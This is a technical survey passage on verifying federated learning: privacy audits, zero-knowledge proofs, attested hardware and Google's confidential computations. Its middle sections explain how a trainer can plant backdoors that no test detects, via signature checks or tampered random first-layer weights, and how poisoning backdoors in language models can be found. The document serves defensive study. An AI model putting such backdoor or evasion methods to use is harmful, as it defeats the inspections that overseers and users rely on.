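A low measured ε can mean that the system is private or that the attack was weak. At 95% confidence, an audit will wrongly flag a correct system at most 5% of the time, but the confidence level does not limit how often the audit will miss a faulty one. For example, if a bug makes a program skip clipping for records longer than 10,000 words, an audit with short canaries would never detect it, however many runs it used. Annamalai and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that if an audit fails to refute a guarantee, users can be assured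 that it holds at some level of confidence.

Andrew and colleagues accept that their estimate is not a formal bound but argue that it can still earn trust. They compare it to SHA-3, a widely used cryptographic function that nobody has proved secure but that experts have tried for years to break. The comparison would be more convincing if many independent teams had attacked federated systems with the same effort. Until then, estimates of this kind should be treated with caution, because Andrew and colleagues' own tests of CANIFE showed that they can be lower than the true ε.

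An audit result also applies only to the kind of attacker tested. On Stack Overflow data with a proven ε of 100, the estimated ε was 1.18 for an attacker who saw only the final model and 89 for one who saw the model from every round. A company that quotes the lower number has to be sure that malicious clients cannot collect the models they receive during training.

These audits work under secure aggregation because they need only the sum of the updates or the final model. But an auditor who sees only sums cannot tell what the server would learn from a single update, or whether the server sent some clients a different model to isolate one victim. CANIFE assumes the server does not do this. If each client adds a share of the noise, an audit measures the protection provided by the clients who took part in that run. It cannot show how much protection would remain if more of them were malicious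 and left out their shares.

Malicious clients can also make another client's data easier to detect, for example by sending updates that make the model react strongly to a particular record. Differential privacy has to hold for every such strategy, but an audit tests the canaries only against what the other clients did during the audit. A server that knows which rounds contain canaries could also cheat by adding the promised noise only in those rounds. Ruling this out requires proof that the server added the noise in every round.

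## Proofs that clients and server followed the protocol

Inspecting the finished model may not show whether the server added its noise in every round of training, or whether someone poisoned the model. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that whoever trains a model can plant a backdoor that no efficient test will find.

### Backdoors that no test can find

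In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company keeps a secret key. A customer who buys its help can change a few trivial digits in an application, such as the last ones of the amount, and the model will approve the loan. On ordinary applications, the model is as accurate as one trained honestly.

One construction works for any model and uses digital signatures. The trainer adds a component that checks whether certain minor digits of the input form a valid signature of the rest, and changes the model's answer if they do. Only the key holder can produce such signatures, so nobody else can find an input on which the model differs from the original. This guarantee applies only to testers who can query the model but not read its code, because someone who read the code might notice the extra component.

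Another backdoor construction evades testers who see every weight and all the training data. It applies to networks whose first layer is random and stays fixed during training. In simplified form, each neuron in that layer computes cos(2π g·x), where x is the input and g is a random direction drawn from a bell curve. A malicious trainer picks a short secret vector s and draws only directions for which g·s is close to a half-integer, such as 0.5 or 1.5. Adding s to an input then reverses the sign of every cosine, which reverses the model's answer. Telling these directions from honest ones would require solving continuous learning with errors, a problem that cryptographers believe is hard. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) has since implemented the construction in code.

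The theorem does not cover every kind of network. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that the 2022 constructions for testers with full access have only one hidden layer. In the cosine version, an attacker without the key can find stronger manipulations than the key provides. Their own backdoor works in deep networks, but only if the first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses the input and the later layers meet smoothness conditions. The trainer plants a vector z that the matrix maps almost to zero, so the inputs x and x + z get nearly the same output, however different they are. If the compression is strong enough, even a tester with unlimited computing power could barely distinguish the model from an honestly trained one. Most deep networks train their first layer, so this result does not cover them either.

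For the models the theorem covers, inspecting the weights cannot rule out a backdoor, so someone has to check the training. That check must include the random numbers, because the cosine backdoor and the one by Bogdanov and colleagues are planted by tampering only with them, while running the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data. In federated learning, the server usually draws the random starting model. Goldwasser and colleagues list three remedies: the checker supplies the random numbers, the trainer proves that it drew them properly, or several servers, at least one of them honest, generate them together.

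### Seven claims about a training run

Rizzini and colleagues divide "the training was honest" into seven integrity claims that can be checked separately. The last column shows how many of the 13 systems they surveyed address each claim.

| Claim | What it states | Cheating it rules out in the hospital example | Systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data binding | The client used the dataset it registered | A swaps its records after seeing the model | 2 |
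| Correct local training | The update follows from the declared training rule | A sends 103 without training | 6 |
| Admissible update | The update is within declared limits | A sends an update longer than 2 | 5 |
| Uniqueness | The evidence belongs to this round | A resends an old update with its old proof | 1 |
| Correct admission | The server admitted exactly the updates that passed the checks | The server drops C's update | 2 |
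| Correct aggregation | The new model follows from the admitted updates | The server publishes 1.9 instead of 1.5 | 10 |
| One result for all | Everyone sees the same model | The server sends A and B different models | 3 |

Few of these claims imply one another. Correct local training implies an admissible update only if the declared training rule includes the limits, for example by requiring clipping. Correct training alone also doesn't establish that the client used its registered data, so a checker needs data binding as well. Correct aggregation implies correct admission only if the server's proof repeats the check on every update. An unchecked server can also combine valid updates incorrectly.

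Overhead does not explain why so few systems cover some of the claims. For uniqueness, tying each proof to the current round is enough. For one shared result, the server can publish a fingerprint of each model in a common log for clients to check. The count of systems that cover uniqueness may be too low, since Rizzini and colleagues also credit two other systems with detecting resubmitted updates. Only VerifiableFL has reported overhead for all seven claims, and it relies on a hardware design not yet available in ordinary computers.

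### Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs

Most cryptographic checks start with a commitment, which hides a value and prevents the sender from changing it later. A common type has the form gᵛ·hʳ, where v is the value, r is a secret random number, and g and h are public.

For a toy version, let g = 2 and h = 3, and keep only the remainder after dividing by 23. Hospital A commits to the value 5 with r = 4. Since 2⁵ leaves 9 and 3⁴ leaves 12, the commitment is the remainder of 9 × 12 = 108, which is 16. The 16 reveals nothing about the 5, because every possible value has an r that also gives 16. To open the commitment as a different value, A would need to know which power of 2 leaves 3. That is easy to find here, since 2⁸ leaves 3, but real systems use groups so large that nobody knows how to find the power.

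Multiplying two commitments gives a commitment to the sum of their values. If hospital B commits to 3 with r = 2, its commitment is 3. Multiplying this by 16, the commitment to 5 with r = 4, gives 48, which is 2 modulo 23. The commitment to 5 + 3 = 8 with r = 4 + 2 = 6 is also 2.

A zero-knowledge proof can then establish a fact about a committed value. Suppose A wants to show that it knows an r for which 3ʳ leaves 12, without revealing that r is 4:

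1. A picks a random number, 7, and sends 3⁷, which leaves 2.
2. The checker replies with a random challenge, 5.
3. A answers with 7 + 5 × 4 = 27, which it reduces to 5 because powers of 3 repeat every 11 steps.
4. The checker confirms that 3⁵ and 2 × 12⁵ both leave 13.

The random 7 hides r because it makes every answer equally likely. Someone who did not know r could prepare for only one challenge, so they would succeed one time in 11 here and practically never in a real system. If A computes the challenge by hashing its own first message, A needs no reply from the checker, and anyone can verify the proof later.

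A variation proves that a commitment contains either 0 or 1 without revealing which. A client can use this to prove that a hidden number is between 0 and 7. The client commits to each of the number's three binary digits, proves that each is 0 or 1, and uses the adding property to show that the digits make up the number.

### Proving that a hidden update is small

With secure aggregation, the server sees only masked updates, so it cannot clip a malicious one. *RoFL* (2021) solves this by turning each masked parameter into a commitment, with the client's mask as the secret random number. When the server multiplies the clients' commitments, it gets a commitment to the sum of the updates, with the sum of the masks as the random number. The unmasking step of secure aggregation reveals this total mask, and the server removes it. The sum of the updates is then the only unknown exponent, and the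 server can find it by search because it is a fairly small whole number. Each client also sends gʳ for its mask r, so the server can check that the masks add up to the revealed total.

The client attaches a proof that every parameter is within a permitted range. Limiting the update's overall length takes more work, because the client also has to commit to the square of each parameter and prove that the squares add up to no more than the limit. It must also prove that each parameter is small, because in modular arithmetic a large sum can wrap around to a small number. For example, in arithmetic modulo 101, an update with the parameters 10 and 1 has squares that add up to 101, which counts as 0, so this long update would pass any limit.

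The choice of proof system greatly affects the size of a proof and the time needed to create it. For 8,192 parameters, *RoFL* needed 5.5 seconds to create a proof of about a megabyte and about half a second to check it. An alternative that compressed the proof to 192 bytes needed about ten minutes to create it, plus about another ten minutes for a one-time setup that everyone has to trust.

To save time, the server can check a random sample of the parameters, chosen after the client has committed to all of them. If the server checks 1,000 of 100,000 parameters, the chance that it misses every oversized one is about 0.004% when there are 1,000 of them, but 99% when there is only one. Sampling is also unsafe for enforcing a limit on overall length, because a single large entry can make the sum of squares wrap around.

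*ACORN* (Bell, Gascón and colleagues, 2023) gives clients a similar way to prove that they masked their updates correctly and kept them within the limits. Rizzini and colleagues list its running times for 500 clients with laptop processors. The proof took each client 3.9 seconds per round for a small digit classifier, 75.6 seconds for ResNet-20 (an image network with about 270,000 parameters), and 226 seconds for a text model. A client that joined all 160 rounds of the ResNet-20 training would spend more than three hours on proofs. Hospitals could easily spare this computing time, but phone owners might not accept it.

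*EIFFeL* (Roy Chowdhury, Guo and colleagues, 2021) has the clients check one another. Each client splits its update and its proof into secret shares and sends one share of each to every other client. The shares are redundant, so the scheme tolerates checkers who lie. Suppose the secret is 5 and the shares are 7, 9, 11 and 13, the successive heights of a straight line that starts at 5. If one checker reports 12 instead of 9, the other three shares still lie on one line, and its starting height is still 5. The server uses this redundancy to recover only the result of each check and the final sum, not individual updates. With 100 clients, the scheme can correct false shares from up to 32 of them. A training round on handwritten digits took 2.4 seconds when 10% of the clients were malicious.

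EIFFeL can enforce any check on a single update that can be expressed with additions and multiplications. It also removes invalid updates and continues, whereas a single malicious client can stop the training if a protocol only detects invalid updates and has to abandon the round. *Armadillo* also guarantees that the server obtains the sum of the valid updates, and the number of back-and-forth exchanges does not grow with the number of clients.

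The limit has to be adjusted during training because honest updates usually shrink. *RoFL* asks clients to report the length of their updates and sets the limit at 1.5 times the median. Clients do not need to prove these reports, because a minority of false reports cannot move the median far.

### Proving the aggregation

A plain sum is easy to check because the product of the clients' commitments is a commitment to the sum of their updates. The server publishes the sum of the updates and the sum of the secret random numbers, and anyone can compare them with that product. One surveyed system, VPFL, combines such commitments with other proofs. For 100 clients and a small digit classifier, its proof of the aggregation took 1.3 seconds to create and 0.7 seconds to check.

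General-purpose proof systems require far more computation for large models. In zkFL, the server proves that it averaged exactly the updates it received, and each client can confirm that the average includes its own update.

| System | Setting | Time to prove | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkFL | ResNet-18, 32 clients | 15 minutes | 7.5 minutes |
| zkFL | ResNet-50, 32 clients | 55 minutes | 27 minutes |
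| *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* | 100,000 parameters, 100 clients | 1.8 minutes | 9 seconds |
| *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* | 1 million parameters, 1,000 clients | 30 minutes | 14 minutes |

The zkFL figures, from Rizzini and colleagues, are for one round. At 55 minutes per round, proving 100 rounds would take almost four days. The other figures, from September 2026, are estimates for a cloud server.

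*End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* proves more than a sum, because it also covers the removal of outliers. Robust rules such as the median are hard to prove. The proof would have to cover sorting the clients' values for every parameter, and it would have to perform the same operations whatever the values are, so as not to reveal their order. The protocol uses a simpler rule:

1. Each client scales its update to length 1 and commits to every entry and to the original length. It also sends the update to the server openly.
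2. The server adds up the scaled updates and measures the angle between each update and the total.
3. It gives each client a hidden mark, which is 1 if the cosine of the angle reaches a public threshold t and 0 otherwise.
4. It averages the updates marked 1, at their original lengths, and proves that it carried out every step correctly.

Step 3 avoids divisions and square roots because proving them takes a lot of computation. If p is the inner product of a scaled update with the total, and N is the length of the total, the cosine is p/N. To show that the cosine is at least t, the server proves that p ≥ 0 and p² ≥ t²·N².

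Across three datasets and six attacks, with 10–40% of the clients malicious, this rule lowered accuracy by an average of 2.7 percentage points compared with attack-free training. The loss was 2.8 points with the median and 1.8 points with an earlier version of the method that was too complex to prove.

The protocol hides individual updates from the public but not from the server, so it suits clients who trust the server to keep their updates private but not to combine them correctly. Because the marks are hidden, clients also can't find out whether the server excluded them. A hospital with unusual patients might be excluded for the whole training run and never know. The rule also seems to have a gap, since it compares only the directions of updates but restores their original lengths. A malicious client could send an extremely long update in a plausible direction, which none of the six attacks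 did. A size limit like ACORN's should fix this.

*PRoVeFL* also hides the updates from the servers, if at least one of several servers is honest. Clients encrypt their updates and multiply them by a shared secret number, and the servers decrypt only the results they need for comparison. If three distances are 2, 3 and 50 and the secret number is 7, the servers see 14, 21 and 350, which is enough to find the outlier. This makes rules such as Krum and the trimmed mean practical to compute. But the common factor hides only the absolute size of the distances, so the servers can still see that the second is 1.5 times the first.

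### Proving the training

To prove that it trained at all, which a size check cannot show, a client has to express its whole training program as additions and multiplications and prove that it carried out each one. Every training step includes a forward pass and a backward pass to compute the gradient, so proving a step takes about 100 times as much work as proving one prediction. Functions such as ReLU, which depend on whether a number is positive, need special treatment.

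Rizzini and colleagues cite work by Abbaszadeh and colleagues (2024) in which proving one training step took 6 to 22 minutes for mid-sized image networks. Checking such proofs takes less than a second, even for models with about 10 million parameters. Phones could not generate these proofs at all, and a hospital that takes 100 steps per round would need 10 to 37 hours to prove each round, or between six weeks and five months for 100 rounds.

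The systems that prove complete training in federated learning have therefore used tiny models. One trained a small network to classify iris flowers and split the work into 90,000 proofs, one for each of 75 records in each of 1,200 passes. Other systems prove something easier. In VerifBFL, a client proves that its model reaches a certain accuracy, and this took about 82 seconds for a digit classifier. The proof stops clients who contribute nothing, but it doesn't rule out backdoored models, which can also be accurate.

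These proofs may come to require less computation. Newer "folding" techniques let each training step extend a single running proof, so checking it does not take longer as training goes on. Clients could also train only a small set of added parameters and leave the rest of a large model unchanged. According to Rizzini and colleagues, Akgul and colleagues (2025) used this approach to prove the fine-tuning of language models, with a proof that also covers which data the trainer was allowed to use.

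### Re-running a sample of steps

A verifier can also check training by repeating part of it. The client saves the model after every step and commits to all the saved versions. The verifier then repeats some randomly chosen steps and compares the results with the saved versions. Repeating a step takes about as much computation as ordinary training, which is far less than a zero-knowledge proof requires.

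If a client falsifies 50 of 1,000 steps and the checker repeats 60 at random, the client escapes detection about 4% of the time. But a client that falsifies only one step escapes 94% of the time, and that one step can replace the model with any other. Sampling works much better if the checker also limits how much each step may change the model, because a client then has to falsify many steps to do much damage.

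An honest client's results may also differ slightly from the checker's, because computers round after every addition and graphics processors don't always add numbers in the same order. With three significant digits, 1.00 + 0.004 + 0.004 gives 1.00 when added from left to right, but 1.01 when the two small numbers are added first. The checker therefore has to accept small differences, and an attacker can hide small changes among them.

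For federated learning, the biggest drawback is that the checker needs the client's data. In a system by Li and colleagues (2024), one of the 13 in the survey, clients send their raw data over an encrypted channel to protected hardware at the server, so the data no longer stays with the client. The hardware then repeats randomly chosen parts of the training. Checking took only 21.4 seconds for VGG19, a large image network.

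Privacy is less of an obstacle when the data is public. In 2025, Prime Intellect used re-execution in training INTELLECT-2, a language model with 32 billion parameters. Outside contributors used their own computers to generate answers to practice problems. Checking machines ran the model on those answers and compared its internal values with fingerprints that the contributors had submitted, allowing for rounding. This is much faster than generating the answers, because a model can read a whole text at once but has to write it piece by piece. The method verified the answers used in training, not private updates like those of hospitals.

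### Proving that the noise was random

Privacy noise is harder to check than a sum, because no single value is wrong. If a server should add noise with a standard deviation of 10 and adds 0.3, it may have cheated or simply drawn a small number. It has to prove how it chose the number:

1. Before the round, the server commits to a secret random number a.
2. The clients jointly publish a random number b.
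3. The server feeds a + b into a public noise generator and adds the result to the sum of the updates.
4. It proves in zero knowledge that the noise came from b and the committed a.

The server cannot steer the noise, because it had to fix a before it knew b. The clients can't calculate the noise and subtract it, because they never learn a. A server that dislikes the result could still claim that the round failed and start again, so the log has to record failed rounds too. The same procedure could generate the random starting model, though in that case the server can reveal a afterwards.

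Two of the surveyed systems use a ready-made tool for this, the verifiable random function. It produces a random-looking number and a proof that the owner of a secret key calculated it correctly. Other researchers have written the entire noise generator as a zero-knowledge proof.

When clients add the noise themselves, such proofs also limit poisoning, because a malicious client could otherwise send any value and claim that noise produced it. In the earlier yes-or-no survey, the proofs would reduce the shift that dishonest respondents can cause from 5.5 percentage points to about 1.

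### Correct training on false records

None of these proofs shows that the data is true. Suppose hospital A registers ten invented patients with an average stay of 205 days and then trains as instructed. A's training step moves the model from 1 to 103, halfway to 205. A could have sent 103 without training, but now the value comes with valid proofs of data binding and correct training. The server could reject stays of more than 60 days, but A could then invent ten plausible stays.

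Rizzini and colleagues acknowledge that poisoning remains possible even when a client proves both claims. They also note that none of the 13 systems fully prevents one attacker from registering many clients, each of which could supply correct proofs for invented data.

In experiments in *RoFL*, an attacker who controlled one client in every round tried to plant a backdoor for a rare type of input while a size limit was in force. The backdoor worked half of the time after 75 rounds on images of handwriting and after 500 rounds on small colour photographs. Clients that followed the training program but used poisoned data were about as effective. Rare inputs are vulnerable because few honest clients have examples that would correct the model. A hospital could take part in every round much more easily than someone attacking through phones.

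Proofs of training make backdoors easier to investigate. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that attackers who can influence a model only through the labels of its training data cannot hide a backdoor the way the 2022 constructions do. If training on labelled examples teaches the model to recognise a trigger, a defender with equally many labelled examples can run the same training and learn to recognise it too. In experiments on four language models, the attack and the defence both succeeded when the secret behind the trigger was simple, and both failed when it was cryptographically hard.

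The theorem does not cover attackers who use their secret to craft training inputs, which a malicious client could do and still prove that it trained correctly. The defender also needs examples of the trigger. Kaneko suggests finding them by running test attacks or investigating incidents. The most direct source would be the clients' training data, but the server in federated learning is not supposed to see it.

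## Attested hardware as evidence

Proving a single training step in zero knowledge takes minutes, even for a mid-sized image network. Protected hardware can run the same step at close to normal speed and sign a statement that identifies the program. Anyone who relies on that statement has to trust the hardware's manufacturer.

### One attestation, step by step

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a computer that the processor isolates from everything else on the machine, including the operating system and the administrators. Intel's SGX protects a single program in an area called an enclave, while AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX protect a whole virtual machine. Rizzini and colleagues describe attestation with two formulas, which in words are

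measurement = Hash(code, configuration, initial state)

report = Sign(measurement, challenge, extra data)

A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if any part of its input changes. Suppose Hospital A wants to send its update only to a particular averaging program:

1. The server loads the program into a TEE, and the hardware computes the measurement.
2. Hospital A sends a fresh random number as a challenge.
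3. The program creates a pair of encryption keys and gives the public one to the hardware as extra data.
4. The hardware signs the measurement, the challenge and the public key. The manufacturer certifies the signing key.
5. Hospital A checks the signature, its own challenge and whether the measurement matches the program it expects.
6. If everything matches, A encrypts its update with the public key and sends it.

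The challenge stops the server from reusing an old report. Including the public key in the report stops the server from forwarding a genuine report with its own key, which would let it read the update.

The attestation report establishes that a genuine chip loaded a program with this fingerprint and that the program supplied this key. It doesn't show that the program is private or correct. Daly and colleagues illustrate how their system handles data with a short program that adds a random whole number from −10 to 10 to a running total, without limiting how much one device can contribute. A device that contributed 1,000 would stand out, yet the program would still pass attestation. Someone still has to read the code or formally verify it, and confirm that compiling it gives the attested fingerprint.

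### Aggregation inside an enclave

The simplest use of a TEE in federated learning is to replace part of secure aggregation. *Papaya* (2021) describes Meta's system, in which each client masks its update and sends an encrypted seed for the mask to an SGX enclave. The enclave computes the sum of the masks, and the server subtracts it from the sum of the masked updates. Clients do not have to exchange masks with one another, so they can take part at different times. A client aborts if the enclave's report shows the wrong program or the wrong settings.

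Meta's later system for statistics, described in *PAPAYA Federated Analytics Stack* (2024), also makes the enclave's code and its hash available for audit. Without the code, a client could confirm only that the enclave runs the program Meta named, not what that program does.

### Recording a client's training

A TEE on the client's side can provide evidence against poisoning. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Trustworthy Federated Learning via Remote Attestation for Mitigating Byzantine Threats*, present Sentinel, which leaves the training program outside the TEE and puts only a recorder inside. The recorder logs two things:

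- **The path through the program.** The log includes every jump, function call and return, so the server can notice if an attacker diverted the program to a malicious optimiser.
- **The use of important variables.** The dataset and the learning rate have to stay unchanged during training. Weights may change only through the optimiser, and gradients have to come from the backward pass.

At the end of each round, the TEE signs the log, the update and the server's challenge for that round. On a Raspberry Pi, this made training about 9–20% slower and increased memory use by less than 1%. The server needed at most 6.3 milliseconds to check a report.

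In simulations with 100 clients, backdoors that worked up to 99.9% of the time against Krum never worked against Sentinel. The attacks either diverted the program's execution or replaced its updates, and Sentinel records both kinds of change. It would not detect data that a client had fabricated before training began. It also relies on some privileged software outside the TEE and does not defend against physical attacks, which a malicious client could attempt because it usually owns the device. Each report includes the update itself, so Sentinel as published does not hide updates from the server.

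### Integrity without secrecy

An ordinary TEE has to keep secrets, because anyone who extracts Hospital A's connection key from its TEE can send any update and still appear to be the attested program. Attackers have often obtained such secrets through side channels, which are indirect signs such as timing or memory access patterns.

*ExclaveFL* (Guo, Paverd and colleagues, 2024), formerly called VerifiableFL, avoids the problem by relying on the hardware only to protect a program from interference. It runs each step of training in an "exclave", whose owner can read everything inside but cannot change it. The only secret, the key that signs reports, stays in a separate security processor.

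After each step, the hardware signs a record with the fingerprints of the step's inputs, code and outputs. An auditor links two records when the output of one is the input of the other, building a graph of the whole training run. In the hospital example, cheating would show up in this graph.

| Cheating | What the auditor finds |
|---|---|
| A changes its training program | A record with an unknown code fingerprint |
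| A sends 103 instead of 3 | An input to the average that no training step produced |
| A skips a required noise step | A link straight from training to the average |
| The server drops C's update | An output from C that never reaches the average |
| A swaps its records between rounds | Two different fingerprints for A's dataset |

The auditor needs only fingerprints, not the hospitals' data. The records can also show that a client first ran a required filter on its data, for example to remove abusive text. But the system detects cheating without preventing it, and the graph doesn't reveal false records that A had from the start.

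Guo and colleagues trained GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, for ten rounds with four clients. Each client had one Nvidia H100 graphics processor.

| Part of the work | Without protection | With ExclaveFL |
|---|---|---|
| Local training | 8,387 s | 8,659 s |
| Adding noise | 1,035 s | 1,176 s |
| Averaging and updating the model | 14 s | 79 s |
| Communication and coordination | 1,286 s | 1,983 s |
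| Total | 10,721 s | 11,897 s |

The run took 11% longer, mostly because each step runs in its own virtual machine and the model has to be moved between them. Signing a record took about 4 milliseconds. With simulated records for 100 clients and 1,000 rounds, an auditor could check all the signatures and build the graph in 19 seconds.

These figures come from a prototype that uses a software substitute for exclaves, because real ones would need changes to AMD's firmware that only AMD can make. The substitute keeps the signing key on the main processor, where it is easier to attack.

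Giving up secrecy also limits how well exclaves can protect privacy. A hospital loses nothing if it can read its own training exclave. But a server could read every update in its averaging exclave, and if the exclave added privacy noise, the server could see the average without the noise. In ExclaveFL, the clients therefore add the noise themselves, and Guo and colleagues suggest adding secure aggregation to hide the updates. The evidence for noise also seems to have a gap. A record proves that a program produced an output at least once, so a malicious client could repeat the noise step until it liked the result and submit only that record.

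### Google's confidential federated computations

Google's design depends on secrecy as well as integrity, because people's data is decrypted on its servers. *Confidential Federated Computations* sets out the plan, and Google's later papers describe working versions. The central component is a key service, called the ledger in the earlier papers, which itself runs in TEEs:

1. Google publishes the key service's code and an access policy, which lists the programs that may process the data. It enters signed fingerprints of both in a public log that nobody can edit unnoticed.
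2. A phone checks the key service's attestation, and checks that the service and the policy are both in the log.
3. The phone encrypts its data with the service's public key, ties the data to the policy and uploads it.
4. When a program asks for the decryption key, the key service checks the program's attestation against the policy.
5. The program processes the data, adds the noise for differential privacy and releases only the noisy result.

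Because of the log, Google cannot show one phone a strict policy and another a lax one without leaving evidence. Each phone accepts a report that any server can store and forward, rather than sending its own challenge, and refuses to upload if the accompanying key has expired.

A policy also has to limit how often a program may use the data. If Google could run the same analysis 100 times with fresh noise, averaging the results would make the noise ten times smaller. The key service therefore keeps a record of past use in the same memory as the decryption keys, so wiping the record destroys the keys too.

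Recovering from a crash needs similar care. Daly and colleagues give the example of a program that trains for 1,000 rounds and releases a model every ten. If it fails in round 206, it may restart from the saved state of any round from 200 to 205, but no earlier. Restarting from an earlier round would release the model from round 200 a second time with different noise.

A company can keep some of the code secret. Differential privacy holds whatever each person's data contains, so secret code can transform the data before the differentially private step. The public code must ensure that the secret code processes each person's data separately and retains nothing from one person to the next.

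This design also fixes a weakness of secure aggregation. A malicious server can still fill a round with fake clients, but the program adds enough noise to protect one real person even if every other client is fake. In the new Gboard training system, phones upload training data instead of model updates, so a malicious phone can submit false text but can't send an arbitrary update.

### What Google has deployed

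Confidential federated analytics was first used in production to find new words for Gboard. *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics* (Van Overveldt and Ramage, 2025) reports that it found 3,600 missing Indonesian words in two days. The earlier method took weeks and guaranteed only ε = 10 per device per day against a server that looked at individual uploads. The new guarantee is ε = ln 3, or about 1.1, per device per week. Ignoring δ, this allows a membership advantage of up to 0.5 for one week's data and 0.8 for two weeks' data combined.

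Lagzdin and Ramage (2025), in *Toward provably private insights into AI use*, describe a second use in the Recorder app on Pixel phones. A language model with 4 billion parameters runs inside a TEE and sorts transcripts into topics such as reminders or business meetings, and Google sees only noisy totals. They call the privacy guarantee user-level, with ε = 1, though Cheu and colleagues define it per upload.

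Gboard's language models followed in 2026. For the Japanese model, the new system collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days and trained on all of them, more than double the number of devices the old system reached in its whole run. Phones rarely failed to finish because they no longer had to compute gradients. Training an English model took three weeks instead of two months. The largest model so far has 10 million parameters, and Daly and colleagues expect much larger ones may need graphics processors inside the protected environment.

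### What an outsider can check

Anyone can watch the public log, even without a participating phone, and list every key service and access policy that phones might accept. They can also rebuild the published programs and compare their fingerprints with the log. For model training, the policy contains the Python program. Daly and colleagues print an example policy that sets a maximum ρ of 0.58, which corresponds to a membership advantage of up to 0.41. Readers can confirm that limit from the policy, but a particular run may use a lower ρ.

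Several things remain outside these checks:

- **The phone's own software.** Google publishes the code that checks attestations, but apps that include it may be proprietary, and outsiders may not be able to rebuild them exactly.
- **Deletion.** The key service erases old keys, but it has no trusted clock, so nobody can verify that this happens on time.
- **Side channels.** The timing of a program or the length of an encrypted file may reveal something about the data.
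- **The choice of uploads.** Google can see which encrypted uploads the program uses in each round, so the privacy calculation cannot count on random selection being secret.

The log can also only reveal a bad policy, not block it. In the system that *Confidential Federated Computations* describes, Google signs the policies. The design allows for a second signature from an independent auditor, but phones do not require one. If Google published a policy without enough noise, phones could accept it until somebody noticed.

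### Attacks on the hardware

All of this depends on an honest manufacturer and on the chip's protection, which researchers have broken several times.

The BadRAM attack of 2024 used a memory module that misreports its size. According to The Record's *BadRAM*, the equipment cost less than $10. AMD released firmware updates and recommended modules that lock the size information. In 2025, three more attacks (WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail) used a small device attached to a server's memory. SecurityWeek reported that the first two worked only with an older type of memory, while TEE.fail also affected the latest Intel and AMD products and the attestation of Nvidia graphics processors.

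In response, Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no mitigations. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) objects that physical access is exactly what enclaves are supposed to protect against.

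Physical attacks are a strong objection to relying on attested hardware in federated learning, because the party that clients want protection from is often the company that runs the servers and can open them at any time. *Confidential Federated Computations* excludes physical attacks partly on the grounds that they require great sophistication, but Schneier on Security quotes a description of one such attack, TEE.fail, as inexpensive, simple and complete within three minutes.

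Restricting physical access to the machines would not be enough either. Tom's Hardware reported on Fabricked, a software-only attack on AMD's protection that researchers presented in 2026. It lets a malicious host read and change protected memory and forge attestation reports.

Exclaves would withstand attacks that only read memory, since these reveal nothing an exclave needs to keep secret. They would not withstand BadRAM, whose impact AMD's *Undermining Integrity Features of SEV-SNP with Memory Aliasing* lists as a loss of integrity. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes a physical attack that could run an attacker's code on the separate security processor. AMD released fixes, although it considered the attack out of scope.

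A TEE failure would also expose more in Google's new training system than in the old one, because it could reveal what people typed and not just their updates. *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* (Gascón and Raykova, 2026) describes a safeguard for simpler statistics. Each phone sends one encrypted message, the server adds the messages without decrypting them, and small groups of phones help decrypt only the noisy total. Individual values stay encrypted even if the TEE fails. Google is introducing this method for SafetyCore, an Android service that helps detect unwanted content. The method computes sums, so it cannot yet replace a TEE that trains a model on raw text.

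### Hardware or zero-knowledge proofs

| | Attested hardware | Zero-knowledge proofs |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of evidence about training | 5–11% lower throughput in ExclaveFL, 9–20% more time in Sentinel | 6 to 22 minutes per step for mid-sized image networks |
| Model size | 124 million parameters in a test, 10 million in production | About 10 million parameters for complete training steps |
| Whom the verifier must trust | The chip's manufacturer, and everyone with access to the machine | Nobody in particular, but the mathematical assumptions must hold and some systems need a trusted setup |
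| What a successful attack could do | Forge evidence and, in designs that rely on secrecy, expose data | Forge evidence |

Attested hardware is the only practical choice today for evidence about a large model's training. Hospitals could still use zero-knowledge proofs for smaller tasks, such as showing that an update is within a size limit, where a proof takes seconds or minutes. Proofs also help most in these tasks, because the client producing the proof may be malicious, and physical access to its own machine does not help it forge one.
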